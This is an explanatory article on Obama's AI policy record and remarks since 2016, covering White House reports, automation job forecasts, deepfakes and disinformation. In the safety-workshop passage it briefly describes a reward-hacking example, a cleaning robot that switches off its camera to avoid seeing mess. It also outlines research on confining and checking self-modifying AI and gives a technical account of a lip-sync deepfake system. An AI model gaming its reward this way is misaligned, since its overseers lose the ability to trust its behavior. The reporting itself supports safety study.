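# Barack Obama on AI risk, jobs and regulation since 2016

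## What did Obama's government do about AI?

Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States, from January 2009 to January 2017. In his last full year in office, the White House published its first reports on artificial intelligence (AI). He has continued to speak about AI since then, discussing jobs, disinformation and what governments should demand of the companies that build it. In September 2026 he called for binding safety laws. Unlike his later speeches and interviews, the record from his presidency consists mostly of documents that his officials wrote and signed, though Obama ordered some of that work and asked Congress to fund some of it.

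Those officials distinguished between narrow and general AI, as Obama also does. Narrow AI, which he calls "specialized" AI, does one kind of task, such as translating text, driving or reading scans. General AI, which he calls "generalized" AI, would be able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do. In 2016 only narrow AI existed, and it was improving fast. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the main AI report of the Obama years, gives the example of a popular image-recognition contest. The best program got 26 percent of pictures wrong in 2011 and 3.5 percent in 2015, against about 5 percent for people. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. AlphaGo could do nothing else without extensive re-engineering, and the council expected general AI to be decades away.

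Most of this progress came from machine learning. A programmer collects past examples, picks a mathematical model with adjustable numbers (often millions of them), and runs a training procedure that tunes the numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. The programmer doesn't have to write rules by hand, so the method works even where nobody can write them down. Much of what worried Obama's officials follows from two problems with this method. Developers may be unable to explain why a trained model gives a particular answer, and a model fitted to past decisions will tend to repeat them.

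Five advisers shaped the policy. John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and chaired the council that coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, signed the main AI report with him and worked with DJ Patil, the chief data scientist, on a report about algorithms and civil rights. Smith's deputy, Ed Felten, co-chaired the new subcommittee that drafted the AI report. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), covered the economics. He told a workshop in July 2016 that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it.

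### Big data and civil rights

The government's work on AI started with surveillance. In January 2014, in a Justice Department speech on reforming intelligence-gathering, Obama asked his counselor John Podesta to spend 90 days studying how large-scale data analysis was affecting the economy, government and society. Podesta's group held conferences at three universities and took more than 70 written comments. Its stated goal was to find out whether privacy law was still good enough. Sullivan (2014), in *White House says big data could be used to discriminate against Americans*, reported for the Associated Press that the meetings with business leaders and privacy advocates also raised the possibility that companies could use the same data to sort people and treat some worse.

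That concern became a major finding of the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014). Podesta's group argued that using personal data to decide who gets a job, a home or a loan is much more serious than using it to choose an advertisement. The group compared the harm algorithms could do to redlining, in which banks drew lines around neighborhoods, often Black or Latino ones, and refused to lend there.

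Technology can also disadvantage people without anyone intending it. Boston developed an app called Street Bump, which used a phone's motion sensor to detect potholes and report them to the city. Poor and elderly residents were less likely to own smartphones, so relying on the app's reports would have sent repair crews toward richer streets. The developers noticed this before the launch and gave the app first to city inspectors, who drive throughout the city.

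Podesta's group had firmer figures on E-Verify, the federal database that employers use to check whether new hires may legally work. A 2009 evaluation found that, at the first attempt, it wrongly failed to confirm 0.3 percent of citizens and 2.1 percent of non-citizens. A later evaluation found that initial mismatches had fallen over five years by 60 percent for citizens and 30 percent for non-citizens. The group rightly presented this as progress, but on those figures the relative gap between citizens and non-citizens had grown.

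There was little evidence of this harm in private hiring and lending. The civil rights advocates who raised the issue could not give Sullivan specific examples of people who had suffered it. Joshua New, in *The White House is Starting to Get it Right on Big Data*, complained that the 2014 review rested almost entirely on hypothetical harms. His complaint seems fair for jobs and loans but less so for E-Verify, where the government had measured the problem.

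In May 2016 the White House followed up with *Big Data: A Report on Algorithmic Systems, Opportunity, and Civil Rights*. mathbabe's *White House report on big data and civil rights* (2016), an admiring blog post, lists the report's authors as Smith, Patil and Cecilia Muñoz, the director of the Domestic Policy Council. The report examines cases in credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice, and attributes some problems to the data people feed into a system and others to how the algorithm itself works.

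Nextgov's *White House: If Unchecked, Big Data Could Lead to Discrimination* (2016) describes the hiring case. An employer that wants staff who will stay gives a program the records of past employees. Because those who lived close to work stayed longer, the program marks down applicants who live far away. It has no information about race or income, but neighborhoods differ in both, so the rule can favor whichever groups live near the office. It also rejects some applicants who would have stayed for years. Civil rights leaders had described this practice to Podesta's group two years earlier.

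The records in that example may be accurate, in which case cleaning the data would not help. Smith, Patil and Muñoz proposed a principle of "equal opportunity by design", which calls for building fairness in from the start. They also thought the technology could help people who have no credit history and whom banks turn away. A lender could use phone bills or education records to score them and offer them loans, although the same records could also tie an applicant to neighbors with little access to ordinary lending.

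The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition that had pressed the issue in 2014, welcomed the report in *Civil and Human Rights Coalition Applauds Big Data and Civil Rights Report* (2016). *Big Data, Background Checks, and Discrimination* (2016), from the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips, called the report too vague to show what the government would enforce or how. The firm also accused the White House of looking at correlation without analyzing causation in another of the hiring cases. GovInsider's *US report warns on big data discrimination* describes the same case, in which a start-up that looks for an early interest in computing will favor men if boys get computers sooner than girls.

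The charge that the report was vague is fair, since it placed no new duty on any employer. The statistical charge is weaker. A requirement that really predicts good work may be defensible even if more men than women meet it, but an early start in computing is only a rough proxy for skill. The start-up in the example, not the report, confuses the two.

### The workshops and the main report

In May 2016 OSTP shifted its focus from data to AI itself. It announced a new subcommittee under Felten and Michael Garris, a scientist at the federal standards institute, and then ran five public workshops with universities and other partners between May 24 and July 7. The workshops covered law and governance (Seattle), social uses (Washington), emerging topics (Palo Alto), safety and control (Pittsburgh), and the economy (New York). More than 2,000 people attended in person. A public request for information,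 which closed on July 22, drew 161 responses.

The responses clearly influenced the report that Holdren and Smith signed on October 12. Most commenters thought that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be a mistake at that time, and that agencies should adapt the rules they already had. The council largely agreed. Under its approach, an agency first asks which risks AI adds to a product and which it removes. It then checks whether existing rules cover the new risks, and adapts them if they do not. If a rule would raise costs or slow down a useful product, the agency looks for a less burdensome way to get the same safety. This requires regulators who understand the technology, so the council told agencies to bring in technical experts at a senior level.

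The council went further than the big data reports in explaining how a well-meaning developer can produce unfair results. It borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a website trains a model to spot false names. Invented names are often unusual, so the model learns that a first name that appears only once in the data is probably fake. The rule works well across the whole population but fails for a small ethnic minority with its own first names, because in a small group more names appear only once. The site therefore locks out real people even though its data represent the population correctly and the programmer has no prejudice.

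The council recommended that federal agencies using AI in important decisions about individuals verify that the systems are effective and fair. It also recommended that agencies funding such systems for states and cities review the grant terms, so that the products are transparent enough and come with evidence that they work. Grant terms can affect courts and police forces that the federal government does not run.

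The safety recommendations came largely from the Pittsburgh workshop. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, argued there that developers should list the bad outcomes they can think of and test for each one, because nobody can read a trained model's reasoning. The council illustrated the point with a photo-captioning program that had labeled some close-up pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla". The program had scored well in general testing, but a specific test on human faces might have caught the error.

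Dario Amodei, then a researcher and now the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke at the same workshop about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he had written with five colleagues. Its running example is a cleaning robot. If the robot earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, it may learn to switch off its camera. Habits it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office. The council quoted these cases at length and called for a mature field of AI safety engineering, like those for aircraft and bridges. It also said that people should not deploy a system unless they have good grounds for confidence that it is safe and controllable. But it named nobody who could enforce this standard on companies, except in industries such as cars and aviation that already had regulators.

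The council recommended studying how to train more AI specialists from more varied backgrounds. Women made up 18 percent of computer science graduates, down from 37 percent in 1984, and 13.7 percent of participants at one of the main AI research conferences in 2015. The council also wanted schools and universities to teach ethics and safety as part of computer science. A separate White House study, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), came out in December and covered AI's effect on everyone else's jobs.

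The council recommended that its subcommittee track progress toward AI milestones at home and abroad, and that industry warn the government when a milestone was near. It noted that commercial labs in 2016 published most of their findings, but that the government would find it harder to follow their work if competition made them secretive.

Of the 23 recommendations, 19 are instructions to the federal government. None is a proposal for Congress to pass a new law, and only that request for information singles out the AI industry. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) observed that the White House had left most of the bigger questions to future legislators. TOP500's *White House Ponders the Ramifications of AI* found that the recommendations dealt mainly with how to get the benefits of AI. Both descriptions are accurate, but whether they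 amount to a criticism depends on how much a legislature could usefully have written in 2016 about systems that mostly labeled pictures and played games. The day after publication, Obama discussed the same issues at the White House Frontiers Conference in Pittsburgh, as EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* had announced.

### The research plan and the money

The council released a second document alongside the main report, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). A task force under Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, who directed the intelligence agencies' research arm, wrote it to decide what research the government should fund. They favored work that industry would neglect. Companies do too little basic research because they bear the whole cost but share the benefit with everyone,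 including their competitors. The main report cites estimates that total research spending was a quarter to a half of the level that would be best for economic growth.

The plan has seven strategies:

- long-term research
- better ways for people and AI systems to work together
- the ethical, legal and social effects of AI
- safety and security
- shared data for training and testing
- standards and benchmarks
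- the supply of researchers

Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the council's preliminary estimate for 2016 was $1.2 billion. Terah Lyons, a White House adviser who worked with Felten, told Federal News Network that she expected the figure to rise in coming years. The plan ends with two recommendations, a framework for coordinating the research and a study of the workforce, and neither includes a spending figure.

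The safety strategy is more ambitious than anything in the council's advice to regulators. Parker and Matheny's group listed reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe. A system may meet conditions its designers never considered, or keep learning after release and change its behavior. Its programmed goal may also differ from what the programmer meant, because human goals are hard to turn into computer instructions. A final paragraph covers the longer-term possibility of software that rewrites itself. The group wanted research on systems that check such software's behavior against its designers' original goals, ways to confine a system during evaluation, and ways for a system to infer what its users value. This was one paragraph in a plan of some forty pages, but it put long-term AI safety on the federal government's list of research priorities in 2016.

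### Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons

The council used cars as its main example of adapting old rules to new technology. Obama's budget proposal for 2017 included $3.9 billion to research automated and connected vehicles and put them on the road. Automated cars could save many lives, since tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year and most experts expected the cars to eventually become safer than human drivers.

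Proving that automated cars are as safe as human drivers is difficult. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a fleet of automated cars were exactly as dangerous, the chance that it would cover N miles without a death would be e^(−N/100,000,000), which falls to 5 percent at about 300 million miles. So a company that relied on road testing alone would need about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers. Developers could learn much more per mile from near-misses, but the car industry had no system for sharing them like the one commercial airlines have, and the council asked the Department of Transportation to work on one.

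The Department of Transportation published its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy on September 20, 2016. The policy gave manufacturers a 15-point safety assessment for designing and testing cars. The assessment was in effect a voluntary standard, though the department could recall unsafe vehicles. The document also offered the states a model policy, to avoid fifty different sets of rules. It explained how the department could use its existing powers, such as recalls and exemptions for test vehicles, and discussed new powers it might seek later.

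The administration regulated small drones more firmly, with a binding rule that took effect on August 29, 2016. The rule allowed commercial flights only by day, below 400 feet and within sight of a licensed operator, and it banned flights over people. The aviation regulator planned to relax those limits as evidence of safe operation came in. The administration was therefore willing to use binding rules for new technology where an agency already routinely wrote them.

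The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012, well before the White House took up AI. According to the National Science and Technology Council's summary, senior defense officials must approve any weapon that can select and attack targets with lethal force on its own, both before formal development begins and before the armed forces field it. The department must also test such weapons rigorously and train the people who use them. The directive neither bans nor encourages autonomous weapons.

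Governments had been discussing lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Other countries wanted to focus on the moment of attack, and some asked whether people would keep "meaningful human control" over decisions about life and death. The United States objected that nobody had defined the phrase. It also refused to count remotely piloted drones as autonomous weapons, because a person flies them. It argued that existing humanitarian law already covers every weapon. Under that law, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. The United States said countries should enforce these rules by reviewing new weapons before adopting them.

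The position on weapons resembles the one on cars, in that experts should apply existing law. It is harder to defend for weapons, because a state reviews its own arsenal, with no outside regulator to oversee it or order a recall. The council seems to have recognized some of this difficulty, since its last recommendation was that the government finish a single policy on autonomous weapons for all its agencies, which officials were still discussing in October 2016.

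### What lasted

None of the 2016 reports was a law, so Obama's successors could have dropped them all, but they kept the research plan and its support for government funding of research that companies neglect. Donald Trump's administration updated the plan in 2019, keeping all seven strategies and adding an eighth on partnerships between the government, universities and industry, according to Next TV's *White House Updates AI R&D Plan*. Joe Biden's administration revised it again. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) reuses text from both earlier editions, calls the existing strategies broadly sound and adds a ninth.

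Some former Obama officials are still working on AI policy, though their agenda has changed. In July 2026, Obama and Biden administration alumni launched the American Innovation Policy Forum, which aims to define a center-left position on AI before the 2028 election. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* reports that the group will hold listening sessions around the country, starting with local concerns such as data centers and their water use, and that its fellows will begin briefing lawmakers in the fall. Its founder, Alex Roark, who worked at the Federal Communications Commission under Biden, wants a national framework for regulating AI as a whole. Ten years earlier, most respondents to OSTP's request for information had advised against broad regulation.

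## What has Obama said AI will do to jobs?

Obama's Council of Economic Advisers (2016) estimated how likely machines were to take over different occupations. It published the estimates that February in *Technology and Innovation*, a chapter of the president's annual economic report. The median probability was 83 percent for occupations paying less than $20 an hour, 31 percent for those paying $20 to $40, and 4 percent for those paying more than $40. Reporters, and later the White House itself, often repeated these figures inaccurately.

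The underlying scores came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who rated 702 occupations in 2013. With a group of AI experts, they first labeled about 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then used a statistical model to compare those labels with job descriptions in O*NET, a Labor Department database. Work that needs little dexterity, originality, persuasion or sensitivity to other people tended to count as automatable. The model applied this pattern to the other occupations and gave each one a score between 0 and 1. Slides posted by the National Academies use the CEA's calculations and list tax preparers, telemarketers and cashiers among the high scorers, and podiatrists, civil engineers and clergy among the low ones.

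The CEA matched each score to the occupation's median hourly wage in 2010, sorted the occupations into three wage bands, and took the median score in each band. The median in the lowest band was 83 percent, so about half of the occupations in that band scored higher and half scored lower.

The 83 percent figure is a median across occupations, so it doesn't mean that 83 percent of low-paid workers will lose their jobs. Suppose the lowest pay band held only five occupations, with scores of 0.30, 0.55, 0.83, 0.90 and 0.97, which have a median of 0.83. If the first occupation employs six million people and the others one million each, the expected share of workers in occupations that become automatable is (6 × 0.30 + 0.55 + 0.83 + 0.90 + 0.97) / 10, or about 51 percent, even if every score is right. With different employment numbers, the share could be higher than the median. The CEA's description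 of its method mentions no adjustment for how many people each occupation employs.

The scores do not forecast layoffs, because Frey and Osborne asked only whether technology could do the work. An employer also has to consider what the machine costs and whether customers will accept it. Another weakness is that every other score depends on the hand labels. Furth (2016), in *The Truth About Low-Wage Jobs and Robots*, called the labelling speculative and argued that machines were more likely to take over some of a worker's tasks than the whole job. The National Academies slides also describe the scores as subjective.

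News coverage soon dropped these limits. HuffPost reported that people earning under $20 an hour had an 83 percent chance of losing their jobs to machines. In December 2016 the White House made a similar mistake, writing that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, although the label on the accompanying chart read "median probability".

The February figures do support a more modest claim, that low-paid occupations looked easier to automate than well-paid ones. This would have been a change from the recent past. The CEA cited research showing that computers had mostly displaced middle-skill workers, such as bookkeepers, clerks and some assembly-line workers, many of whom then took lower-paid jobs. It also stressed that the pace of change matters. If an invention made half of all jobs obsolete within a year, retraining people could take decades,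 but if the same change took many decades, mass unemployment would be much less likely.

### Why the estimates ran from 9 to 47 percent

In December 2016, the White House released *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, a study signed by Furman and four other senior officials. It reported that researchers' estimates of the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two ranged from 9 to 47 percent.

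The high figure is Frey and Osborne's, which JPMorgan Chase explains is the share of American employment in occupations with a score of at least 70 percent. It therefore includes every job in an occupation that scores just above 70 percent but none in an occupation that scores just below.

The low figure comes from Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They argued that machines take over tasks, and that an occupation is made up of many tasks. They used an international survey of adults to see what people's jobs involved. Two bookkeepers may have the same job title, but if one spends half the week advising clients, software that does the accounts will change that person's job without ending it. They estimated that only 9 percent of jobs had such a high share of automatable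 tasks that machines might replace the whole job.

The task-based method is the better guide to which jobs could disappear entirely. It may still understate job losses, because an employer may keep only five of ten clerks if software does half their work. Neither method counts the jobs that new technology creates.

Furman and his colleagues compared these figures with normal turnover. Shrinking and closing businesses eliminate about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, and other businesses add slightly more. Even the 47 percent estimate comes to only about 1.2 percent a quarter if the losses are spread equally over ten years. The economy could probably absorb that if the losses were gradual and scattered. But the officials also cited evidence that workers who lose their jobs in events such as plant closings still earn at least 10 percent less ten years later, so total employment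 can recover even when many of these workers' earnings don't.

The officials expected less-educated workers to suffer most. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn estimated that 44 percent of American workers without a high school degree had highly automatable jobs, compared with about 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree. The officials thought AI still could not match human creativity, judgment or social intelligence, and that robots were too clumsy for much manual work.

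Their most detailed estimate concerned drivers. The CEA counted about 3.7 million driving jobs, including 364,000 self-employed drivers who worked through ride-sharing services. It estimated that automated vehicles could replace 80 to 100 percent of heavy-truck drivers, or 1.3 to 1.7 million jobs, but only 30 to 40 percent of school-bus drivers, who also look after children. Across all kinds of driving jobs, the technology might eliminate or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million. The CEA warned that this could take years or decades, and it did not subtract any new jobs from the total.

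The officials proposed three strategies:

- investing in AI, because faster productivity growth would make the country richer
- educating and training people, from early childhood through later changes of career
- helping workers through the transition and making sure they share in the gains

The third strategy included stronger unemployment insurance, more bargaining power for workers, and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. In 2014 the United States spent 0.1 percent of its national income on programs such as training and job-search help, compared with an average of 0.6 percent in other OECD countries. Little in the program was specific to AI, and the officials acknowledged that most of their proposals would be worthwhile even without it. The program therefore depended less on an uncertain forecast.

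### What Obama predicted

Obama gave his own view in a *Wired* interview published on October 12, 2016, with the magazine's editor, Scott Dadich, and Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. He said he leaned toward optimism because earlier technologies had led to new jobs and higher living standards. Futurism's *Obama* quotes him as saying that "high-skill folks do very well in these systems" because machines extend what they can do. He expected low-paid, less-skilled people to become increasingly redundant and their wages to suffer.

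So far this matched his economists' figures. But in a later passage, quoted by BIEN, a network that promotes discussion of basic income, he said that AI would also displace some high-skill jobs if the work was repetitive enough for a computer. He called it "indisputable" that as computers did more of the work, people's pay would depend less and less on how much they worked. His economists were less certain, noting that wages and productivity have usually risen together, although many American workers had seen little benefit from productivity growth since the late 1970s.

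In his *Farewell Address to the Nation*, given in Chicago on January 10, 2017, Obama said that the next economic disruption would not come from overseas, and that automation would make many good middle-class jobs obsolete. The White House study, published less than a month earlier, had instead emphasized low-wage workers.

Obama spoke about drivers again in May 2017, saying that the 3 or 4 million Americans who made a living by driving would be out of work (Fortune, 2017). This was a much stronger claim than the CEA had made. His range is close to the CEA's count of all driving jobs, including those it expected to survive in some form, and he described the losses as certain, while the CEA had described them as possible.

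In July 2018 Obama gave the annual Nelson Mandela lecture in South Africa. According to CBS News' transcript, he called technology the biggest challenge facing workers in countries like the United States, and said it would also make it harder for South Africa's president to find work for more people. He talked about driverless cars and automated services, and predicted that it would become harder to give everyone meaningful work. This differs from predicting mass unemployment, because people might still have jobs, but worse ones.

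In a November 2023 interview for the podcast *Decoder*, Obama said that the more he looked into AI, the more he believed it would be as disruptive as its supporters expected (quoted in Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs*).

Obama made his most specific forecast on April 3, 2025, at Hamilton College in New York State. According to Rev's transcript, *Obama Speaks at Hamilton College* (2025), he said that the most advanced models could already code better than "let's call it 60, 70% of coders". The best programmers would use AI to do more, he said, but much of the routine work would go away. He expected the same in law, accounting and other white-collar professions, and thought the change would be as disruptive as automation had been for steel mills and textile factories.

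Obama gave no source for the 60 to 70 percent, and his wording suggests a rough guess. Even an accurate figure would not show how many programmers will lose their jobs. The OECD researchers' objection applies here too, because programmers not only write code but also work out what customers need and decide whether a system is safe to release. Obama partly allowed for this by separating routine coding from the work of the best programmers. He also predicted that machines would not learn to tell as good a story as people do, show compassion, inspire a child or build a team. That prediction is riskier because it assumes a limit on what future machines can do, and he gave no reason for that limit.

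At the end of May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a more extreme forecast, telling Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Obama shared the interview on X, as *Barack Obama and Steve Bannon agree on something* (2025) describes, and wrote of AI's "rapidly accelerating impact" on jobs and the economy. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, had given Axios a similar warning about people under 30. Obama did not adopt Amodei's numbers as his own forecast. In later remarks published by the Obama Foundation, he said that AI was already replacing some coding jobs in Silicon Valley.

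### What he proposed

Obama's proposals have changed less than his predictions. In June 2016 he told *Bloomberg Businessweek* that the 40-hour week, the minimum wage and other labor rules would need updating, according to Business Insider's *President Obama hints at supporting unconditional free money*. In the *Wired* interview he wanted the country to reconsider what it pays for. He argued that teachers, nurses and caregivers earn little for valuable work that computers do badly, but he did not suggest a way to raise their pay.

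Obama was more concrete in his farewell address, calling for a "new social compact" with better education, stronger rights to form unions, an updated safety net, and tax reform so that the companies and people who gain most from the new economy pay their share. These ideas closely resemble the strategies his officials had published in December. In May 2017 he added that society should spread work around, so that a small group of people no longer worked 80 or 90 hours a week for huge incomes. In 2023 he again discussed the length of the working week, and questioned the American practice of tying health insurance to employment.

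At Hamilton he mostly asked questions, such as how a country should distribute the abundance that machines might produce and where people will find purpose if they have less work. He also advised students to choose a liberal arts education unless they were among the top 1 percent of coders. That may help individual students, but it does little for an economy in which many graduates are competing for fewer jobs.

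Obama has been most cautious about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. When Ito raised the idea in 2016, Obama said the next 10 or 20 years would bring a debate about whether it was the right model and whether most people would accept it. Splinter's *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life* (2016) correctly reported that he had not endorsed it. He was more open to it than Hillary Clinton, then running to succeed him, who had said in June that she was "not ready to go there". In the Mandela lecture, he said countries would have to consider ideas such as a universal income, a review of the working week and retraining for young people. The Washington Free Beacon reported this as support for a universal income, which overstates what he said.

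The December study, signed by Furman and other officials, instead proposed supporting people who lost their jobs while keeping them in the labor force, mainly through training, job-search help and insurance. It listed stronger unemployment insurance and programs to create jobs as options if AI displaced a large share of workers.

There is a good economic case for their approach. Paying each of roughly 250 million American adults $10,000 a year would cost about $2.5 trillion annually, and much of it would go to people who don't need it. If the government funded the payments by cutting existing programs, some poor families could end up with less. Cash also wouldn't help a former truck driver qualify for another job.

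A basic income would reach people whom targeted programs miss, including parents and caregivers who do unpaid work, a group Obama had mentioned. Nobody would have to prove that AI, rather than trade or a recession, had cost them their job. Retraining, by contrast, only helps if there are jobs to train for. Furman and his colleagues accepted this point in a short section on "the end of work", which they labeled speculative. They wrote that if production needed little human labor, society might have to distribute what it produced by some means other than wages.

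The choice between training and insurance on one hand and a universal payment on the other therefore depends largely on how many jobs AI leaves for people. Furman's group thought the most plausible result was higher wages and more leisure for a wide range of workers. If they are right, training and insurance are the better use of money. If the link between work and income weakens, as Obama has predicted, a universal payment becomes more attractive. But he has also said repeatedly that a job provides dignity, structure and purpose, and a basic income cannot replace those.

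### Have the forecasts come true?

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in an essay that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Fortune (2026) described the essay as a data-driven rebuttal that clashed with Amodei's warnings. The earliest date in Amodei's forecast has passed without the unemployment he described, but the forecast runs until May 2030, so it has not failed yet. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) shows that the two companies disagree about whether AI will destroy white-collar work or make it more productive. Both sell the technology, so neither is a neutral source on its effects.

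McCrory's finding is good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by mid-2026, but we can learn much less from it about particular groups. A law firm can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off, and a graduate who takes a job in a café instead counts as employed. Those losses would show up in hiring, pay and the kinds of jobs young people get well before they had much effect on the national unemployment rate.

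Most of Obama's own forecasts are hard to test in the same way. He gave no date for the loss of driving jobs, and at Hamilton he said the need to reorganize society could be five or ten years away. Testing his claim that work would become less meaningful would require evidence about the quality of jobs as well as their number.

The 2016 prediction by Obama's economists that automation would mainly threaten low-wage jobs remains unconfirmed, and the reasoning behind it looks weaker than it did. The scores were based on the assumption that machines would struggle with originality and complex thinking, so many highly educated workers appeared safer. By 2025 Obama was describing AI that outperformed most programmers, and Amodei was warning about jobs in technology, finance, law and consulting. These forecasts and claims about ability do not prove that well-paid workers have lost more jobs than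 cashiers or clerks, but they do show that expectations about who would be affected had changed. Obama had allowed for this in 2016, when he told *Wired* that repetitive high-skill work could also be at risk, and his farewell address did not single out low-paid work.

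## What did Obama say about deepfakes, disinformation and AI rules up to 2023?

Deepfakes of Obama appeared before he said much about them. A deepfake is realistic video, image or sound of a person, made or altered by machine learning. Early techniques worked best with hours of clear footage of one face, and there was plenty from Obama's presidency. In 2023 he told Nilay Patel, the editor-in-chief of The Verge, that he had probably been recorded more than any other human in history, because smartphones arrived while he was in office.

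### Two fake Obamas

*Synthesizing Obama* (Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017) describes a system that turned a recording of Obama's voice into video of him speaking the same words. The three computer scientists, at the University of Washington, downloaded 300 of his weekly presidential addresses, about 17 hours of footage. They trained the system on 14 hours and kept 3 to check the results. The addresses were free to use, and in all of them Obama sat near the center of the picture and faced the camera.

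Only the area around the mouth was synthetic. The system took the rest of Obama from an existing address, in five steps:

1. It cut the sound into overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds and described each slice with 28 numbers, covering its volume, its mix of frequencies and how both were changing.
2. A neural network with a memory of earlier sounds converted those numbers into a mouth shape, based on 18 points around the lips. The network ran 200 milliseconds behind the sound, because people often open their mouths before they speak.
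3. For each shape, the system found frames in the existing address where Obama's mouth looked similar, and blended them into a new image of the lower face.
4. It slowed the existing address in places, so that Obama's head kept still when he paused.
5. It adjusted the jawline and pasted the new mouth into the picture.

In the third step, the system blended frames by taking the weighted median color for each pixel. Each frame's weight was e^(−d²/2σ²), where d is the difference between its mouth shape and the desired one. The mouth flickers if σ is so small that a few close matches dominate, and the image blurs if σ is large enough for poor matches to count, so the system set σ separately for each mouth shape. Teeth still came out blurry, so a person had to pick a frame with clear teeth by hand, and the system copied the fine detail from it.

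The researchers also trained versions on 3 minutes, 1 hour and 7 hours of footage. The lip movements improved with each increase, including the last, from 7 hours to 14. Few private people had that much video of themselves in 2017, which gave them some protection. The team did not expect that protection to last, and suggested that a network trained on Obama might need much less footage to learn another face.

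The system produced video without sound, so the voice had to come from another source. Steve Seitz, one of the three researchers, said in the University of Washington's *Lip-syncing Obama* (2017) that "you can't just take anyone's voice and turn it into an Obama video", and that the team had deliberately avoided putting other people's words in his mouth. But the team had also tried the system on a voice impressionist. Suwajanakorn and colleagues reported that the lip movements still looked reasonable, though quality fell as a voice became less like Obama's. The project kept to Obama's real words mostly because the researchers chose to.

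In April 2018, the filmmaker Jordan Peele and BuzzFeed made a fake video of Obama to warn people about deepfakes. Peele, who had often impersonated Obama on television, wrote and performed the script. The video producer Jared Sosa pasted Peele's mouth over Obama's in real footage, then replaced Obama's jaw with one that moved with Peele's. He did this in After Effects, a common video-editing program, and smoothed the result with FakeApp, a face-swapping program. According to BuzzFeed News, the smoothing took more than 56 hours of automatic processing.

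Obama did not speak any of the words in the video. Peele voiced both the obscene insult to Donald Trump and the warning that enemies can now make anyone appear to say anything. The video soon reveals the impersonation, but a clip of only the opening would leave that out.

The video had more than 4.8 million views by September 2018, according to Fortune's *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018). A California legislator told Local News Matters that watching it had convinced him something had to be done (*Can California crack down on deepfakes without violating the First Amendment?*).

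### The Stanford speech

In April 2022 Obama spoke twice about disinformation, which is false or misleading material that people spread deliberately. He spoke first at a conference run by the University of Chicago and *The Atlantic*, then set out his argument at length at Stanford University on April 21. *Barack Obama Speech on Technology and Democracy* (Hendrix, 2022) is a corrected transcript of the Stanford speech.

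Obama conceded that social media did not create racism or political division, and that some of the most outrageous material comes from traditional media, but he blamed the platforms for spreading such material. They depend on advertising income, so they collect data about users and arrange each person's feed to keep them engaged. Inflammatory posts hold attention, so the ranking software promotes them, and people who want an audience learn to write more of them. On a phone screen, a scientist's article and an advertisement for a miracle cure can look much the same. Meanwhile, advertising money moves from newsrooms to platforms, and the remaining reporters have to chase attention too.

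He thought this suited governments such as Russia's, because propaganda that nobody believes can still work if it spreads enough doubt that citizens stop trusting any source. Obama said his administration had known before the 2016 election that Russia was interfering. He regretted failing to see how susceptible Americans had become to lies and conspiracy theories.

His evidence was stronger for some of these claims than for others. He said that people were dying because of misinformation, and noted that about one in five Americans was still refusing a COVID vaccine. That figure doesn't measure how many would have accepted one if they had seen different posts. He was more careful about an experiment in which researchers paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for almost a month, warning that it was only one study. The viewers' opinions on some questions moved by five to ten points. This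 suggests that what people watch affects what they think, but the experiment tested television channels, so it is weak evidence about ranking software.

AI took up only a few sentences of the speech. Obama expected it to make disinformation more sophisticated, and said he had seen demonstrations in which a figure that looked like him said things he had never said. He thought that without standards, the consequences for elections, courts and the rules of evidence would be "frightening and profound". In court, for example, a convincing fake can mislead a jury, and the mere possibility of fakes lets a guilty person claim that a real recording is fake.

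Obama's main proposal was that platforms should have to show researchers and regulators how their products work. Companies already remove some posts, but users learn to stay just inside the published rules, and a company that earns money from engagement has little reason to go further. Obama thought the bigger issue was which posts the software promotes, and people outside the companies could rarely find that out. He compared the platforms to a meat-packing company with a secret method for keeping hot dogs fresh. The company doesn't have to publish the method, but it does "have to tell the meat inspector". He pointed to a bipartisan Senate bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, and to the European Union's Digital Services Act.

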